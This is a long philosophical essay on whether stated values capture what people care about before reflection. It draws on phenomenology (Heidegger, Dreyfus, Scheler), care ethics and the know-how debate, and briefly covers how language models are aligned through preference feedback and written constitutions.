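# Can stated values capture what a person cares about before reflection?

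## The question and its terms

People respond to what matters to them before they describe it. A host at a dinner notices that one guest has gone quiet and, without stopping to think, changes the subject. When a friend asks him about it afterwards, he says, "I value kindness." Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers disagree about how such a statement relates to what the host did. His answer may be sincere, but someone who heard only the answer would not know what he noticed in the guest's silence, why changing the subject seemed better than asking a direct question, or why he acted when he did.

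A person cares about something when it matters to them in an ongoing way, which shows in what they notice, feel and do. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) borrows a similar definition from the nursing writers Patricia Benner and Judith Wrubel, for whom caring means that "persons, events, projects, and things matter to people". Pre-reflective responsiveness is responding, as the host did, to what a situation calls for without first forming a judgement or consulting a principle. Stated values are what a person or group says matters to them, in general words, after some reflection.

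Articulation, the step between the two, means putting into words something that a person felt or did without words. Rousse describes it as turning a vague sense that "something is off" into a concern that people can share and act on together. One of his examples is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women see more clearly the mistreatment they already knew from work, and organise against it. Articulation can evidently add to what a person felt, as well as lose part of it.

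Stated values vary in how general they are. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a study of people who use language models for research, some participants named broad values such as transparency, while others named values specific to their work, such as "research understandability". Writers also use the word "values" for different things. *Five Theses About Caring* treats caring as a form of valuing. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, takes values to be, roughly, facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. A value in either sense could exist without anyone having stated it.

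### Care, affection, preference and habit

The host may hardly know the guest and may not like her much. Care does not require warmth or goodness. As Rousse points out, drug cartels care about their operations.

Care also differs from preference, which ranks one option above another. In *Freedom of the Heart*, the philosopher Bennett Helm describes caring about a goal as wanting it and also feeling fear when something threatens it, hope when it comes within reach, anger at people who obstruct it and frustration at repeated failure. On his view, these emotions and desires all focus on the same object, and would still do so in new situations. If the host cares about his guest's ease, he will be relieved when she brightens and sorry to learn later that she went home upset. A preference for one topic over another involves none of these emotions. Frankfurt (1998), in *Some Thoughts About Caring*,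 complained that philosophers explain action with too few concepts, almost all of them based on desire.

Economists and some AI researchers work with revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose rather than what they say. Gabriel explains a known weakness of this method, which is that many different reward functions (numerical scorings of outcomes) can make the same behaviour the best choice. The host's change of subject is equally consistent with concern for the guest, boredom with the topic, or a dislike of silences.

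Habit is the hardest of the three to separate from care, because both work without deliberation. Rousse (2025), in *Language, Technology, & Care*, observes that everyday convention produces "automatic" behaviour that can become disconnected from what people care about. Helm describes Martin, an executive absorbed in his career, who resolves to care about his daughter's soccer. He can make himself attend and cheer, and the cheering may become automatic, but it remains a simulation as long as his wish to behave like a caring father drives it. It becomes care when that wish drops out and the match itself moves him. So a habitual response can also be genuine, depending on what it responds to. A host who changes the subject at every lull, because hosts do, would have looked the same that evening, but would also change the subject on a night when the guest was quiet and content.

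Harry Frankfurt would object that care is reflective from the start. As Helm reconstructs his account, to care about something is to endorse one's desire for it wholeheartedly, by having a further desire that the first should move one to act. If Frankfurt is right, there is little care "before reflection" for words to miss. Helm replies that a person can wholeheartedly want to be moved to help the victims of a distant famine and still not care about them, which shows that endorsement is not enough for caring. He adds that a traditional housewife may never have asked herself whether she wanted her role and may still take great pride in a well-run home. This second case is meant to show that endorsement is not necessary, but it persuades only a reader who already accepts pride and satisfaction as signs of care. *Five Theses About Caring* also challenges Frankfurt's view by claiming that some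 animals care, though a follower of Frankfurt could answer that what animals have is something less. The host's case seems to favour Helm, because the host would feel relief and regret whether or not he had ever considered what sort of host to be.

### Four meanings of "capture"

Capturing in words what a person cares about can mean describing it, predicting how the person will respond, guiding another agent by it, or expressing it without changing it. People who argue about stated values often misunderstand each other because one side means description and the other means guidance.

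"I value kindness" works fairly well as a description. If the host's emotions follow the pattern Helm describes, kindness is a fair name for much of what matters to him, so the statement is true, though it gives little detail.

It is much worse as a prediction. Suppose that a month later another guest falls silent when someone mentions hospitals, because his father has just died in one. This time the host stays with the subject, because he senses that the man would like to talk. Both acts were kind, but a friend who knew only that the host values kindness could not have predicted which he would choose. A friend who had noticed that the host always steers conversation away from money could predict some of his evenings rather well while knowing next to nothing about what he cares about. An account of a person can therefore describe what he cares about without predicting what he does, or the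 reverse.

For guidance, imagine that the host falls ill and asks his brother to take over and to be kind. The brother follows the instruction by asking a quiet guest, across the whole table, whether she is all right, and she is mortified. In his talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Oliver Klingefjord complains more generally that nobody can tell from a word such as "freedom" how or when it applies, and that two people may understand it quite differently.

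Perhaps the brother only needed a longer instruction, but one could exist only if the host's tact is codifiable. A judgement is codifiable if someone could write it down as general rules that give the right answer in new cases without further judgement. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in performance or judgement and cannot fully put into words. If the host's tact is entirely tacit, the brother would have to learn it by attending many dinners.

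The remaining test, expression without alteration, is whether the host's care stays the same after he puts it into words. Helm reserves the word "valuing" for being concerned with one's own caring, and he holds that it brings pride and shame about one's motives. People can value in this way, he adds, without ever having said so. But a host who has announced that he values kindness has a new reason to watch himself for it, and some of the attention he gave the guest may now go to himself. In *Ah Motiva 2*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) suggests that a written record that so-and-so is a good friend would change the value in another way, by fixing it more tightly than the "naturally messy distributed caring" did. According to the forum post *Value systematization*, people who go on to tidy several values into a system must balance simplicity against preserving the values they already had, and utilitarians,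 who end up caring primarily about welfare, have gone a long way towards simplicity. The philosopher Charles Taylor thought that articulating something always partly shapes it. A sentence might therefore describe the host's care correctly when he says it and fail this test within the week, though whether the change is for the worse is a separate question.

### The main positions

Some writers hold that stated values distort care. Rousse (2025), in slides for an Oxford seminar, calls values abstractions from caring that people then mistake for fixed realities. A milder position is that stated values express care incompletely but usefully. Rousse himself grants that statements of "our values" help people plan and choose between alternatives, and Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want richer, "thick" models of value that can tell an enduring value from a passing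 preference. A third position, opposed to both, is that responsiveness is already conceptual. On this view, the host could see the silence as discomfort only because he had the concept of discomfort, so everything he saw could in principle be put into words, even if he never finds them.

The last position is that reflection should correct what a person cares about, so stated values shouldn't be judged by how faithfully they capture it. Frankfurt held that "it is by caring about things that we infuse the world with importance" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Reasons of Love*). *The Moral, the Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002) disputes this because caring can also blind people to what is really important to them. If the guest had gone quiet because another guest insulted her, the host's deft change of subject would have spared the offender. On reflection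 the host might wish he had spoken up, but a perfectly faithful account of what he cared about at the time would preserve his mistake.

These positions contradict one another less than their defenders sometimes imply. The conceptual claim is about what words could describe in principle. A person could accept it and still think that what people actually say about their values misleads anyone who acts on it.

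### Alignment, and how language models learn from people

AI researchers call the same problem value alignment, which *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) defines as the challenge of ensuring that autonomous artificial agents act in line with people and their values. This definition leaves open what an AI system should follow. Gabriel distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences (what the person would want if rational and well informed), interests and values, which can conflict. He also argues that no amount of data about what people do settles what a system ought to do, since people can be mistaken.

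A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Predicting text well does not by itself make its answers helpful or safe, so developers train it further. Two methods of doing so are relevant here.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give each answer a score, r. In the usual form, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

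P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. The developers then adjust the language model so that it produces answers with high scores. Nobody has to say what made an answer better. Some newer methods do without the separate reward model, but *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that they still depend on data about preferences.

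The other method starts from a constitution, which here means a written statement of values and principles that a developer uses to train an AI model. A model can replace the human readers in judging which of two answers better fits a principle, and the developer uses its judgments in training. Klingefjord quotes one such principle from the constitution of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot: choose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood".

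A constitution is a set of stated values. A comparison between two answers is closer to what the host did, since it concerns a particular case and needs no reasons. But it is hard to call the comparison pre-reflective, because the reader sits at a screen, weighs two texts about strangers and often has written guidelines to hand. Researchers don't always say which of these they take values to be. Smart and colleagues annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences in their place. Their sample probably exaggerates the role of preferences, because they built it from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human preferences. The sampling is less likely to explain the lack of definitions.

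### What each kind of evidence could settle

The host's own description is the only direct source on what the moment was like for them, including whether any thought came before the act. But the description is put into words afterwards, so anyone who uses it to show what words leave out is relying on words, whose adequacy is in dispute. Philosophical argument can settle whether it is coherent to claim that something escapes all words, and whether care should be the standard, but it cannot measure how much a particular statement misses.

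Field researchers can watch skilled people at work and compare what they do with the manuals and codes that are supposed to guide them. This comparison mainly shows how well such documents guide people, and the researchers can't control the situations they observe. Experimenters can ask half of a group to state their reasons before choosing, leave the other half alone, and see whether the choices differ. This is the most direct test of whether stating reasons changes what people choose, though the choices in experiments tend to be quick and minor.

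Surveys can test whether stated values predict behaviour, for example whether people who say they value kindness behave more kindly. A weak correlation would be ambiguous, because the statements might be poor guides or the researchers might have measured the wrong behaviour. Computational work can quantify the same problem by comparing a model that learns from examples of human judgement with one that works from written criteria. The articulability gap is the part of shared human judgement that the first model learns but the written criteria do not recover. A large gap would show that the criteria people have written so far fall short, but not whether someone could write better ones.

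## What first-person description reports

Phenomenology is a philosophical method of describing experience as people live it, before bringing in any theory of what causes it. The German philosopher Edmund Husserl founded it around 1900. An economist might explain the host's change of subject by his preferences, and a neuroscientist by events in his brain. A phenomenologist asks how the moment appeared to the host, such as whether he saw a silent woman and concluded that she was uncomfortable, or saw her discomfort directly.

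Theories easily slip into first-person descriptions. Martin Heidegger, in *Being and Time* (1927), remarks that a person who opens a door simply uses the latch. Having that experience takes no special frame of mind, but it is hard to set aside later interpretations of it, for instance that the person first perceived a metal object of a certain shape and then decided to press it.

### Equipment, breakdown and care

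Heidegger asked what it means for anything to be, but he began with the things people use every day, which he called equipment. No piece of equipment makes sense alone. A pen belongs with ink, paper, a blotting pad, a table and a lamp, and each is there to do something. The person writing takes in the room as a place to live in before picking out the objects in it. Other people belong to this network too. A shoemaker cuts a shoe to fit its wearer, so the wearer is part of the work before coming to collect the shoe.

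A carpenter pays no attention to his hammer while the work goes well, because his mind is on what he is making. Heidegger says the hammer "withdraws", but hammering still has "its own kind of sight", which guides the hand. Nobody could get the same understanding just by staring at the hammer.

People start to notice things when something interrupts their work. A carpenter notices his hammer when it is damaged. If the nails are missing, the hammer and planks lie there uselessly and annoy him. Or something stands in his way, and he has to deal with it before going on. He now notices features that played no part while he was working, such as a crack in the handle, and he notices what the hammer was for. He also becomes aware of the whole workshop as something he knew all along. Even then, he still sees the hammer as something to mend or push aside, not yet as a mere object with properties.

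People seldom say what matters to them until something breaks down. If the host's new topic had upset his guest further, the host would have become aware of what he was trying to do. On Heidegger's account, he could then have described his purpose correctly, because he had it before the failure. But he would have talked mainly about the part that failed, and might never have mentioned what he does well at every dinner, such as seating shy guests beside easy talkers. Statements of value that people make after quarrels and disappointments are probably also biased toward what went wrong.

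Care is Heidegger's name for the structure behind all such activity. A person is always ahead of himself, already in a world, and alongside the things he meets there. The host is ahead of himself because he acts for the sake of an evening that is not over and, more distantly, for the sake of being a certain sort of friend. He is already in a world because he did not choose the customs of dinner parties or the mood he woke up in. He is alongside the plates, the wine and the woman who has stopped talking. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger places care "before" every attitude and situation, meaning that it is always in them. Willing and wishing depend on care, so it cannot be built out of them. Care belongs to theory as much as to practice, so a person who merely looks at something has it as much as one who takes political action.

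The structure Heidegger describes is so general that everyone has it, a careless host as much as a kind one. Caring in the ordinary sense is about particular things, as when a host cares about his guest's ease and not about football scores, and Heidegger's structure doesn't specify what those things are. He adds that things must already matter to people before they can want or judge anything. If he is right, people always state their values after things already matter to them, though their descriptions can still be correct.

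### Value as an added property

Heidegger distrusted the word "value" because he associated it with a picture of the world he traced to Descartes. In that picture, a material thing is fundamentally something extended in length, breadth and depth. Colour and hardness come next, as effects on the senses, and "useful" and "beautiful" come last, as labels for an otherwise neutral thing. A hammer, for example, is a lump of wood and iron plus a value.

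Heidegger objects that nobody has explained what it means to add usefulness to a lump of matter. If usefulness is one more property of the lump, it belongs to the lump in the same way as its weight, and adding it teaches the philosopher nothing about what it is for a hammer to be useful. He also argues that the account is circular, because philosophers must already have looked at the hammer in use to know which properties to add, and that experience is what they set out to reconstruct.

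The charge of circularity is persuasive about the order in which people experience things, but less so about what exists. A physicist could agree that people first encounter hammers as tools and still hold that hammers consist of neutral matter. Heidegger rejects this compromise, saying that being ready for use is how such things are "in themselves", not a subjective colouring that people add. Even an accurate description of hammering doesn't establish that claim about what hammers are.

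His objection also does not apply to most ordinary talk of values, since someone can say "I value kindness" without believing that kindness is a label on neutral events. It does count against analysing the host's evening as a set of neutral facts (a lowered gaze, twenty seconds without speech) to which the host then applied a value.

### The body and absorbed coping

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty shifted the description from tools to the body that uses them. A practised typist may be unable to say where a letter is on the keyboard, although her fingers find it at once. Merleau-Ponty held that her knowledge is in her hands and appears only when she types.

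The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took two ideas from Merleau-Ponty. The "intentional arc" is the close connection between a person and the world, in which the person retains a skill as a readiness to respond to situations rather than as a stored picture or rule. "Maximal grip" is the body's tendency to adjust until the situation feels right, as when a visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting. People who refine a skill also find that situations call for more finely differentiated responses. *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* traces this point to Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception*. For example, a host who has given a hundred dinners can tell a tired silence from a hurt one. "I value kindness" was equally true of him at his first dinner, so it doesn't describe what he has learned since.

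Absorbed coping is Dreyfus's term for skilled action that runs without deliberation or self-monitoring. Dreyfus (2007) explains it in *Response to McDowell* by distinguishing affordances from solicitations. A door affords leaving the room to anyone of the right size and skills, whatever they are doing, but it solicits only a person who is about to leave, whose hand takes the shape of the doorknob as they approach it. In fully absorbed coping, people respond to solicitations directly, without any sense of an "I" who is acting. Dreyfus quotes Jean-Paul Sartre's description of running after a streetcar, in which "there is no I", and recalls a chess grandmaster who told him that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes made a move before he had taken in the position.

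Dreyfus distinguishes such action from mere reflex. It can succeed or fail, and people take responsibility for it because they can break it off. If something goes wrong, the brain sends an alarm and the person starts to pay attention. But experts who attend to what they are responding to generally drop to mere competence.

Dreyfus's most vivid examples come from sport and chess, but he claims the same for taking a walk, giving a lecture and being absorbed in a conversation, which would include the host's. White, in *Hubert Dreyfus*, describes skilful coping as Dreyfus's model case of human intelligence and agency. In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart extended the account to ethics by applying their earlier five-stage model of skill to moral life.

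Coping is different from caring. Cappuccio and Wheeler claim in *Ground-Level Intelligence* that nobody absorbed in coping is ever wholly indifferent to the world around him. That may be so, but a pickpocket working a crowd is also absorbed, and he closely follows his victim's attention because he cares about the purse, not the victim. A description of someone's fluent, unreflective responses to another person therefore leaves open whether he cares about that person.

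### Another person's need

Dreyfus's doorknobs leave out the case in which another person's need calls for a response, which two writers on ethics described. The Danish theologian and philosopher K. E. Løgstrup began *The Ethical Demand* (1956) with trust. He argued that people who talk to each other make themselves vulnerable, if only by expecting an answer, and so each has some power over the other's life. For Løgstrup, this power brings with it a demand to look after that life. The demand is unspoken, and it may differ from what the other person asks for. The person who faces it has to use their own imagination and understanding to work out what would help.

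In later work Løgstrup described trust, mercy and open speech as responses that arise before anyone chooses them. In one of his examples, a friendly secret police officer comes to question a woman under Nazi occupation. She knows what he is, but she has to keep suppressing an impulse to talk to him as she would to anybody else. Løgstrup used the case to show how strong such impulses are, but it also shows that they can serve a person badly, since the woman needed her judgement to hold this one back.

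The American philosopher Nel Noddings gave a similar account in *Caring* (1984). A parent who hears a baby cry at night feels "I must do something" before asking whether parents have a duty to get up. Noddings called this natural caring. She analysed it as engrossment, a receptive attention to the other person, together with motivational displacement, in which the carer's energy shifts to the other's needs. Sometimes the carer is exhausted or dislikes the person, and the feeling comes with resistance or does not come. She then draws on her memories of caring and being cared for, and on an ideal of herself as someone who cares, which Noddings called ethical caring. Noddings did not want a universal principle here because she thought situations between people differ too much for one to apply.

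The actions Noddings and Løgstrup describe involve thought. Noddings's parent may lie awake wondering what is wrong with the baby, and Løgstrup requires people to use their understanding. Both deny that a principle has to come first. A host who hesitated for half a minute over what would help his guest would fit their accounts, but Dreyfus would not count him as an absorbed coper. One can therefore defend the importance of pre-reflective care without also claiming that people act best when they have no sense of themselves.

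The descriptions are less convincing as accounts of what people ought to do. The host feels his guest's unease as a demand on him, but this does not prove that he has an obligation. Felt demands are also strongest at close range. Noddings accepted in *Caring* that she was not obliged to care for starving children on another continent, because she could not complete that relation without abandoning people already in her care. Many readers found this hard to accept. A stated value, such as the equal worth of every child, applies even to children its holder will never meet and may feel very little for.

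### Scheler on value in feeling

These writers all place something before stated values, but they disagree about whether it is free of value. Max Scheler, a German philosopher of the generation before Heidegger's, held that values themselves are given in feeling. He argued this in *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values*, published in two parts in 1913 and 1916, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Max Scheler*.

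Scheler distinguishes a state of feeling from the act of feeling something. A pain is a state, and people can suffer, endure or occasionally enjoy what may be the same pain. Some feeling is directed at things beyond the person's own states, and in Scheler's view it presents values much as sight presents colours. This feeling tends to come early, and people can find a stranger repellent or a poem beautiful long before they can name the qualities responsible. This reverses the Cartesian order that Heidegger attacked, in which people encounter a neutral object first and its value last.

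According to *The Phenomenology of Value*, a study of Scheler's theory, we are only "subliminally aware" of values in everyday feeling and preference. These values later "precipitate in language" as predicates, obligations, moral rules and norms of virtue.

If Scheler is right, the host already felt the value before he reflected, and his later sentence named it. It is then misleading to contrast care, as something prior to reflection, with values, as products of reflection. But the name may not preserve everything he felt. He felt that this woman's ease mattered more at that moment than the end of a good story. "Kindness" is broadly accurate, but it leaves out both the ranking and the occasion. A more precise sentence could restore some of that. On the view that values distort care, a more precise sentence might only distort it in greater detail.

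Scheler's account also allows for a kind of error that a theory of coping has trouble describing. If feeling detects values, it can miss them, as eyes miss things in poor light. A host who feels nothing amiss when one guest insults another has overlooked something. But the account also makes a strong claim about what exists, because it treats values as objects in their own right. *The Phenomenology of Value* compares them to Plato's forms, the timeless originals that Plato placed behind the things we see. Readers who don't believe in such objects can still accept Scheler's description of people as evaluating in feeling before they judge. Heidegger would probably have objected that Scheler still turned values into objects, but the two agree that the host did not at first perceive the silence that evening as neutral.

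### Dreyfus and McDowell on concepts in action

Dreyfus's account of coping conflicts with the view that the philosopher John McDowell set out in *Mind and World* (1994). McDowell holds that concepts are at work in all human experience, including experience that nobody reflects on. In an abstract on PhilArchive, he describes perceptual experience as informed by capacities that belong to human rationality, and says something similar holds for intentional action. On this view, when the host sees that his guest is uneasy, he takes in a fact that he could then doubt or give as a reason.

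In *Overcoming the myth of the mental*, Dreyfus (2006) accused McDowell of embracing the "Myth of the Mental". Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, takes this myth to be the view that everything intelligible to people is conceptual. Dreyfus argued that people share non-conceptual coping skills with infants and the higher animals. He compared human understanding to a building, with these skills as the ground floor and conceptual thought as the upper storeys.

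McDowell replied in *What Myth?* (2007) that he had never held the view Dreyfus attacked. A concept in his sense can be as specific as the situation that calls for it, and he had argued that no set of rules can codify virtue. The standard example is a shade of colour for which someone has no name. She can remember the shade and reason about it, so she can already bring it under a concept. In a passage quoted in the blog post *categorial unity* (2007), he grants that a person may never single out a given piece of experience or find words for it. He maintains only that the piece is present in a form that concepts could capture. He accused Dreyfus in turn of falling for a "Myth of the Disembodied Intellect" by assuming that the mind stands apart from bodily life.

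Both men made concessions. Dreyfus admitted that he had wrongly assumed concepts must be general and wrongly credited McDowell with the view that the mind is at its best when detached from action. He agreed that a carpenter who finds a hammer too heavy for the job is using a concept fitted to that situation, and denied only that the carpenter uses such concepts while the hammering goes well. He also conceded that there is always an "I" who plans and starts an action such as going for a walk, but he found no "I" in the movements that make up the action. McDowell agreed that any account of agency must allow for flow.

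Cheng points out in *Self, Action, and Passivity* that Dreyfus changed his objection to McDowell. He first set detached rule-following against coping with particular situations, and later set subjectivity against absorbed coping. The later version is more interesting because it no longer depends on a misreading of McDowell.

McDowell and Dreyfus still disagreed about action in which a person pays no attention to himself. McDowell held that the capacity for self-awareness operates even then. Dreyfus called this a category mistake, because people exercise a capacity on particular occasions, as when a woman who knows French speaks it, and having it does not mean that it pervades everything else they do.

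McDowell's best evidence is that experts can answer questions about what they did. Chuck Knoblauch was a baseball player who lost the ability to make routine throws, and Dreyfus blamed the trouble on his thinking about them. McDowell observes that even when Knoblauch was playing well and not thinking about his throws, he knew that he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. McDowell expects a chess master to be able to explain a move in the same way. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a review of a volume of essays on the exchange, replies that such answers are true but banal, because they do not explain why the person did this particular thing at this moment. Fuller explanations may be reconstructions after the event. "I wanted to put her at her ease" is banal in this way, because it doesn't explain why the host first let another guest finish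 a story, or why he then began to talk about gardens.

Taylor Carman's contribution to that volume is the most useful for the host's case. He observes that people in conversation are guided by their sensitivity to tempo, mood, reciprocity and how long a subject has gone on, although these sensitivities are hard to conceptualise. His point holds even if the self does not disappear. The host may have been aware of the guest, her silence and himself, and still have been unable to say what in the timing moved him. Bergamin (2016) reaches a related position from Dreyfus's side. He argues that practical experience needs a "translation" before it can be put into concepts, but that in human beings the conceptual and the non-conceptual depend on each other. A child who grows up with the word "embarrassed" may well notice embarrassment sooner.

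However, O'Connor objects in *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest* that if nobody can reconstruct an absorbed action, as Dreyfus holds, then nobody can ask whether the person acted for the wrong reasons. Van Grunsven makes a similar complaint about Dreyfus's treatment of practical wisdom. Because he pictures deliberation as detached reasoning or the application of rules, and treats wise action as more basic than deliberation, he makes it hard to hold wise people accountable for what they do. Both criticisms apply most directly to people whose fluent habits include a prejudice. For example, a host who always directs the serious conversation to the men at the table without thinking is coping skilfully, but his guests are still entitled to ask him why he does it.

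Whether McDowell or Dreyfus is right matters less to the question of stated values than it seems to. McDowell's concepts include ones that a person could express only by pointing, as in "that shade" or "like that". If the host told his brother to draw a guest out "like that", he would be expressing a concept in McDowell's sense, but the instruction would be useless if his brother had not been in the room. So even if McDowell is right that everything in the host's experience is conceptual, words may describe it adequately only to people who were there. If Dreyfus is right, words can't capture the finest sensitivities, but "I wanted to put her at her ease" is still a true and useful description of the act as a whole.

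### How far anyone can check the descriptions

Every description in this literature is itself an articulation, including Dreyfus's claim, made in lectures and journal articles, that reflection transforms absorbed experience. Zahavi asks how Dreyfus could know this. To show that reflection falsifies an experience, a person would need some other access to the experience to compare with the reflective report, and it is hard to see what that could be except more reflection. Husserl used this argument against a critic in 1913. Dreyfus cannot rely on interviews with experts either, because he regards their explanations as rationalisations after the fact.

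Zahavi also finds Dreyfus unclear about whether absorbed coping is an experience. Dreyfus compares the coper to a pilot whose radio beacon stays quiet until the plane drifts off course, and writes that while the pilot is on course "there is no experience at all". If absorbed coping involves no experience, a phenomenologist has nothing to describe.

Zahavi holds that reflection brings both a gain and a loss. Husserl accepted that reflection alters experience, but thought that at its best it spells out and accentuates what was already there. The young Heidegger went further and argued that describing life is a spontaneous part of living it, so a good description imposes nothing foreign on it. In *Being and Time*, he conceded that his account of people as care might seem "farfetched and theoretically contrived" (quoted from an online copy of the chapter *Care as the Being of Dasein*), and answered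 by citing an old Latin fable in which the goddess Care shapes the first human being out of clay. The fable shows that he was not the first to think of people this way, but it is weak evidence that the idea is correct, because the storyteller was also putting experience into words.

Few people have given these descriptions, and most of them are professional philosophers. They return to the same examples: a hammer, a streetcar, a remark by one grandmaster. A single clear case, such as the door latch, is enough to refute the claim that all intelligent action begins with a judgement. But to show that expertise is usually free of thought, or that most of daily life goes on without a sense of self, Dreyfus would need to know how often such cases occur.

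The philosophers also disagree about the experiences they describe. Dreyfus reads Sartre and Heidegger as describing action without a self. Zahavi cites later work by Sartre and early lectures by Heidegger in which both say that all experience includes an implicit acquaintance with oneself. Dreyfus grants in a footnote that Heidegger may agree with McDowell here. Phenomenology has no agreed procedure for settling such disagreements. When two careful people consider the same kind of experience and only one finds a self in it, each can say that the other's description is influenced by a theory.

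Performers disagree as well. Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, describes thinking about how to answer the music while she danced, and whispering "stretch-lift-whoosh" to herself to keep her mind on the task. She thinks dancing on autopilot produces performances without spark. *Chess and the conscious mind* reports two small studies of chess players, and argues from them and from players' own accounts that people deliberate consciously even in games where each side has one minute. This counts directly against Dreyfus's example of the grandmaster, though two small studies are not much evidence either.

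Agreement among experts would not settle the matter, because they can all be wrong. Many cricket batsmen have believed that they must keep their eye on the ball to bat well, and have had a strong impression of doing so, but experiments described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found that they do not. This mistake is a particular problem for the method because it concerns the batsmen's own attention, on which first-person reports should have the most authority. The reviewer also cites evidence that highly experienced pilots analyse situations more than less experienced ones do, contrary to the idea that experts leave analysis behind, and complains that philosophers on both sides have made little use of research on skill.

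## Arguments over whether responsiveness can be put into rules or words

Philosophers can argue about rules without trusting anyone's report of what acting feels like. They ask what a person has to know to act well, and whether anyone could write that knowledge down. People who say that nobody could put the host's tact into words may mean that it is not codifiable, so that no rules would settle what to do at every new dinner without further judgement. They may instead mean that it is not sayable, so that no words, including stories and comparisons, would convey it to a listener. Or they may mean that it is not learnable, so that nobody could pick it up from examples and practice. Something can be learnable, and partly sayable, without being codifiable. Most people learn to recognise a friend's handwriting and can say a few useful things about it, but few could write rules that would let a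 stranger catch a good forgery.

### Ryle's regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the view that an action is intelligent only because the person also performs an inner act of considering a rule or a fact. He called people who hold this view intellectualists. An intellectualist would explain the host's good timing by supposing that he first consulted a maxim such as "draw out a quiet guest". Ryle's main argument runs roughly as follows:

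1. Suppose that every intelligent act requires a prior act of considering a rule, and of considering it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. The host might think of the wrong maxim, or think of the right one too late.
3. So before considering the rule he would have to consider a further rule, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series, yet people do act intelligently. The supposition is therefore false.

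Ryle also described a regress that begins once the person has the right rule in mind. In his example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, because he would have to know how to apply that one too.

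The numbered argument is valid, but an intellectualist can give up its opening assumption. The host can act on his knowledge that the salt is in the blue jar without first reminding himself of it, and he might use his maxims about guests the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes that philosophers still dispute how to reconstruct the regress. Ryle knew of the milder position that a skilled person knows the rules "implicitly", and called it a "shuffle". He replied that a fool might have all that implicit knowledge and still not know how to use it. This reply makes the same point as the chess example, and it is more persuasive than the regress because it applies whether or not anyone consults a rule.

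Ryle held that the reasons for a skilled person's actions can always be stated in principle, and that people who write cookery books extract principles from what good cooks do. Such rules help learners, and he called them "banisters for toddlers". He also wrote that experts can only show us what they know, not tell us. This is consistent with his view that the reasons can be stated, if a correct explanation of a skill does not pass the skill on.

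According to Ryle, giving good advice also requires the ability to abstract from cases, express the result and impress it on the hearer. A tactful host may lack all three abilities. The host had told his brother only to be kind, and when the brother mortified the quiet guest, the host's poor teaching may have been as much to blame as any limit on what words can do.

### Knowing how as a kind of knowing that

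Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, reject Ryle's distinction and argue that knowing how to do something is one kind of knowing that something is so. Roughly, a person who knows how to do something knows an answer to the question of how she could do it. The answer has the form "this is a way for me to do it", which states a fact, so knowing how is knowing a fact. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes their example of Hannah, who knows how to ride a bicycle. On their account, there is some way of riding that Hannah knows is a way for her to ride.

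People often seem to know such a fact without having the skill. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, describes someone who knows that kicking the ball a certain way is a way to score, but does not know how to score. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that Hannah must know the fact "under a practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something, and people can think about one fact in several ways. A shopper may see on a security screen that a man in a grey coat is about to walk into a glass door, and stop only when he realises that he is the man. Similarly, a spectator and a striker may know the same fact about how to score, but only the striker thinks of it in the way that guides a kick.

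Adding this condition means accepting much of what Ryle wanted. The host could tell his brother, truly, "Moving to an easy subject just as the story ends is a way for you to put her at her ease." The brother would then know the fact, but not in the practical way. Telling him another fact would not help, because he could fail to know that fact in the practical way too. So whether philosophers classify tact as knowledge of facts makes little difference to how well the host can teach it by stating facts.

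The condition may not save the theory. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it does not adequately answer the problem, which he illustrates with a person who knows that something is a way to swim but still doesn't know how to swim. Intellectualists can also reply that the regress stops because an automatic process selects the right fact, without a further act of thought. This risks turning skill into what Ryle called drill, by which a circus seal learns complicated tricks without exercising intelligence. Bäckström and Gustafsson, in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, argue that the regress has a broader target than Stanley recognises, and that readers overlook how sharply Ryle separated skill from habit.

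### Wittgenstein on following a rule

Even someone who has a rule in mind needs to know what counts as following it. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), with an example that McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) takes up. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, and nobody can get him to admit a mistake.

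The argument is that a person's words and actions so far form a finite record, and any finite record fits more than one way of continuing. So nothing in the record guarantees the next step, not even the pupil's sincere statement that he is adding 2 each time. A further rule for reading the instruction would not help, because he could interpret that rule oddly too.

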